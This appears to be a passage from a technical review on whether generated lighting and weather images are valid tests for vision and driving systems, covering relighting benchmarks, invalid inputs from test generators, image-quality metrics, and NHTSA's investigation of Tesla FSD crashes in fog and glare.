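*UniLumos* reports that relighting models often produce misaligned shadows and overexposed highlights. It attributes these errors to training that rewards closeness in a latent space, where the codes for two pictures can be close even if one picture is physically wrong. UniLumos adds a check on depth and surface normals estimated from its output. *LightMover* (2026), which presents a model for moving a lamp within a picture, describes the model's shadows as coherent and physically plausible, and offers example pictures as evidence.

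Two benchmarks from 2026 measure such claims against real photographs, and at first they seem to disagree.

Giroux and colleagues tested 16 image generators from the past four years on 23,023 photographs of 1,006 indoor scenes. The photographs came from the Multi-Illumination dataset, which Wong and Kolter also used for their real lighting changes. Every scene in the dataset contains a grey ball, which Giroux and colleagues covered. They then asked each generator to paint a matte grey ball in its place and compared the direction of light on the painted ball with that on the real one.

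Newer generators were no more accurate than older ones, although they were larger and had trained on more data. The generators tended to light the ball from the front, and their errors grew as the real light moved away from that direction. Most adapted the shading to the ball's position in the room, so they weren't simply copying the colours next to it.

Küchler and colleagues are more positive about the six editing models they tested. They describe the best as remarkably consistent with real physics. Google's Nano Banana Pro ranked first, and Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model, ranked third. Errors were most likely in the parts of a room that got little light from the lamp.

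Their score uses the ratio of brightness with the lamp on to brightness with it off. If turning on the lamp raises a table's brightness from 0.2 to 0.6 and a distant wall's from 0.2 to 0.22, the ratios are 3 and 1.1. A model that draws a lamp twice as strong gets 5 and 1.2. The score subtracts the median ratio from each value and divides by the typical distance from that median, which cancels the lamp's strength and any change of exposure. It therefore doesn't penalize a model for drawing a brighter lamp, but does penalize it if the distant wall brightens as much as the table.

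The two results are fairly consistent if the visibility of the light source matters. Küchler and colleagues put the bulb and its stand in view, so a model can work out where the light should fall. In the Multi-Illumination scenes, the flash is out of view, and the model has to infer its direction from the shading. Driving images are usually closer to the Multi-Illumination scenes because the sun is seldom in the frame. On this evidence, a generator may draw convincing light around a visible street lamp but still render sunlight incorrectly.

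Both benchmarks cover only indoor scenes and general-purpose models. They don't include fog, rain or snow, and they don't test IC-Light, the relighting model that ITA and LightD use.

### When the search changes the right answer

An image with perfectly realistic lighting is still a bad test if its correct label has changed. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens with five tools that search for inputs a classifier gets wrong. They started from images of the digit 5 and of pizza, and had 220 people label the results, two per image.

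They call a picture valid if people can assign it to any class in the task, so a 5 that has turned into a clear 6 is still valid. They separately count how many valid pictures kept their original label, which is closer to the earlier sections' meaning of validity. The table gives their results for house numbers and for photographs.

| Tool | What the search changes | House numbers: recognizable | Of these, still a 5 | Photographs: recognizable | Of these, still pizza |
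|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Brightness and patches of pixels | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixel noise | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | A generator's early layers | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 61% | 9% | | |

Sinvad is the closest to TACTIC and MIRAGE because it also searches a generator's latent code. People could read 90% of the house numbers it generated, but only 9% of the readable ones still showed a 5. For the other 91%, the classifier's "error" may have been the correct label. The search naturally leads to this, since the easiest way to stop a good classifier from outputting "5" is to generate a different digit.

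The photographs came out much better, but each tool made only 20, and the two assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's. A pizza also looks very different from most other objects, whereas a few strokes can turn a 5 into a 6. Road tests are probably more like the digits than the pizza, because a steering angle can change by any amount and even slightly redrawing a bend changes the correct angle.

Automatic checks didn't reliably catch the bad pictures. Riccio and Tonella tried two. Both use a network that learns to compress and rebuild the original training images, and both reject any picture the network rebuilds poorly. On average, the checks agreed with people 78% of the time. They passed all 20 of Sinvad's photographs, including four that both assessors had rejected. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, one check rejected 65 of the 75 that people could read and accepted all 18 that they couldn't.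 DeepXplore had often lightened the black background, which never happens in the training images. A check like this would be a poor filter for lighting tests, because testers want to try unfamiliar light.

### Which scores predict how a car will behave

Realism may matter less if a score can predict whether a driving system will respond to a generated image as it would to a real one. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) studied this in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, using images translated from a simulator's style into a photographic one. The study doesn't cover weather, but its translation models belong to the same family as UNIT.

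One study used matching simulated and real images for two tasks: finding vehicles on ordinary roads and keeping a 1:16 scale model car in its lane. It translated the simulated images with CycleGAN and with pix2pix, which learns from matched examples, and saved each model at three stages of training. It then compared the driving system's error on each translated image with its error on the matching real image, and calculated how well 13 existing scores predicted the difference.

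FID had a correlation of 0.64 with the prediction error in lane keeping, but only 0.24 in vehicle detection. Each task used six translation models. If each model contributes one point, neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.81.

In lane keeping with CycleGAN, translated images that were closer to the real ones, as measured by PSNR, tended to produce smaller steering errors. But in vehicle detection with pix2pix, closer images tended to produce larger errors, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35.

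The best predictor was OC-TSS, the score behind the segmentation check that Baresi and colleagues used. Lambertenghi and Stocco created it by retraining a segmentation network on the classes relevant to each task, then comparing the images only on the most important class, the road or the vehicles. Its correlation with the prediction error ranged from 0.15 to 0.57, always in the expected direction. Even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation (0.57² is 0.32), so the score left most of the variation unexplained.

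Evaluations of generated light and weather should measure whether the edited image preserves what the vision system needs from it. A low FID is weak evidence that a driving network failed because of the weather, and an intact road outline is better evidence, though far from conclusive.

### The same street in clear weather and in fog

The most direct test would compare failures on generated weather with failures on real weather in the same place. The ACDC dataset makes this possible because it pairs street photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night, with photographs of the same places in normal conditions. A tester could add generated fog to the clear photograph, run a detector on that image and on the real foggy one, and compare which objects it misses in each.

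Generated fog should make a detector fail on the same images as real fog, not just at the same rate. Suppose a detector is shown 1,000 road signs in both real and generated fog, and misses 100 in each. If it misses the same 70 signs both times, the generated fog is a good substitute for the real fog. An overlap of only ten signs is what chance alone would produce, and would mean that the two fogs are causing different failures.

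Paired images from drives on different days show different cars and pedestrians, so the comparison works best for fixed things such as kerbs, signs and lane markings. Someone must also estimate the density of the real fog from the pictures so that the generated fog can match it.

None of the driving attacks in the earlier sections includes such a test. Waymo's *Drive&Gen* comes closest. It reports planner errors in both generated and real rain, but the real rain came from different drives, so the comparison can't show whether the planner failed in the same places.

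### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crashes under investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, are the clearest evidence that reduced visibility matters outside the laboratory. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after a Tesla Model Y running FSD, the company's driver-assistance system, struck and killed a pedestrian. The number of crash reports has since risen from four to nine.

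In 2026 NHTSA raised the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this step means the regulator has found enough to suggest the problem may be real and significant. The article also reports that nearly all of the 55 documents then in the public file were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, so outsiders had little to check.

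In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the impact. After the pedestrian's death, Tesla updated the software that detects a degraded view. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's data have led to under-reporting.

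NHTSA's letter of 2 July, the most recent step on record, contains 24 requests for information. In one, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays the trade site Electrek. Tesla had to reply by 12 August or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. After an engineering analysis, NHTSA either closes a case or moves towards a recall.

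Most of the image attacks measure errors in steering angles, labels or maps. In the Tesla crashes, the car also failed to recognize in time that its view was poor, a failure that few of the attacks measure. Generated weather could be a misleading test of whether a system can recognize a poor view. Real glare scatters light inside the lens and saturates the sensor, while an image model may add a bright haze to a frame that still has the noise and sharp edges of a clear one. A detector that responds to the sensor's behaviour could catch real glare but miss generated glare, or the reverse.

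Nobody knows what the cars in the nine real crashes would have done at the same spots in clear air, and the crashes don't give a failure rate without the number of miles driven in fog or glare. Matched images can supply the clear-air comparison, but only if the generated glare affects the cameras' output as real glare does.
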